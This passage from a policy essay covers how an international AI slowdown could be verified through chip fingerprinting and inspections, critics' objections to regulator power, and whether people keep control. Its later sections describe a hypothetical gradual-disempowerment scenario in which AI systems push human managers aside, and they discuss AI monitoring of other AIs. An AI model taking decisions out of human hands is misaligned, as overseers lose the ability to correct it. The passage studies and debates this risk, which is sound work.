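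Countries can use inspections to check that others are keeping an agreement. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than 2,600 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Similar checks would be harder for AI because, while missiles are large and have only one purpose, a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions.

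In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. Inspectors could then tell whether a large group of chips had trained a bigger model than the developer admitted.

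This method suits a cap on training better than a waiting period. During a waiting period, inspectors mainly need to know what a finished model is doing, and a model that writes code for its successor uses chips in much the same way as one that writes code for a bank. A complete halt to large training runs would be easier to verify than a speed limit in this respect, because inspectors wouldn't have to distinguish permitted large runs from forbidden ones.

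But a halt gives governments a stronger motive to cheat, and a single violation would matter more. Amodei ranks a broad slowdown or pause as the hardest form of international cooperation and doubts one is possible soon, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*. Easier steps on his list include shared tests before release and bans on plainly dangerous uses.

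### Who benefits and who watches the regulator

Many smaller companies suspect that the leading companies want rules that will protect their own position. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, asks why a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should define safety standards for the whole world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that companies that want to slow down can simply do so. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports both objections and Amodei's reply to the second. Amodei says the authorities might treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as illegal collusion, so the companies would at least need an exemption from competition law.

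The objection is stronger against some of the five principles than others. Licensed testing and embedded evaluators cost roughly the same whatever a company earns, which favours large companies. A waiting period mostly burdens whichever company is ahead. If it applies only to models that advance the frontier, a company that is catching up doesn't have to wait, and the leader loses part of its lead. An industry-wide limit on the rate of progress could have the opposite effect by making it harder for a slower company to overtake a faster one. Amodei has published less detail on this principle than on the other four.

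Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, worries more about the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. For example, an administration might hold back a model from a company that had criticised the president and approve a similar one from a friendlier company. Officials might also be too lenient if they hoped to work for the companies later.

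Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. This would probably mean written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal to a court. These protections work for many other regulators, but they take time, and a court case could last longer than several generations of AI. A fixed waiting period reduces the problem because it applies automatically and leaves officials little to decide. The power to extend the wait restores some of their discretion.

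### Whether people would remain in control

A slower path could still end with AI systems making the important decisions. OpenAI employee Dean Ball believes many people in the industry expect this but seldom say so openly. In *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published as his personal view, he imagines a business in which AI does the research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than people do. Competition would then push human managers aside, as in the gradual disempowerment scenario.

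In November, Axios reported that rival executives were criticising a view they believed was common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he held this view. In a reply that thezvi quotes, he says that giving AI the power to govern would be a terrible idea for the same reasons that autocracy is, even if AI made decisions faster or better. He distinguishes this from letting AI carry out particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He says that some tasks, including autonomous AI research, may need limits, and that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

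Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's public statements have been consistent. But he charges that the companies intend to build superintelligence without a workable plan for keeping people in charge of it, so they will hand over control whether they want to or not. The only alternative he can think of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligence.

The disagreement is about whether people can hand over many separate tasks and still keep control of the whole. Suppose a company's board must approve every change to its training methods, but an AI system proposes the changes and the board can no longer judge them. If the board approves everything, it keeps its legal authority but loses most of its real influence. If it rejects proposals it doesn't understand, a competitor with a less careful board moves ahead. A 60-day waiting period for each proposal would help only while people can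 understand the proposals in that time.

OpenAI's proposed limit addresses this problem more directly, because it would hold AI near a level that people can still follow. The AI researcher Boaz Barak has a related proposal to use trustworthy AI systems to monitor others, and to keep the trustworthy ones ahead. According to Mowshowitz, even this plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. More modestly, Apollo Research asks companies to report to the government how much of the AI development process they have automated. Officials would then know how much of the work people still did, though the reports would not keep people in control.

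Amodei wants democratic governments to oversee powerful AI, and told CBS that some combination of them might eventually share in governing it. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replies that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such systems at all, and that nobody has held that vote. The five principles would let officials block a particular model that posed an unacceptable risk, but voters who objected to superintelligence itself, however safe, would still need a prohibition like the one Casar and Sanders propose.
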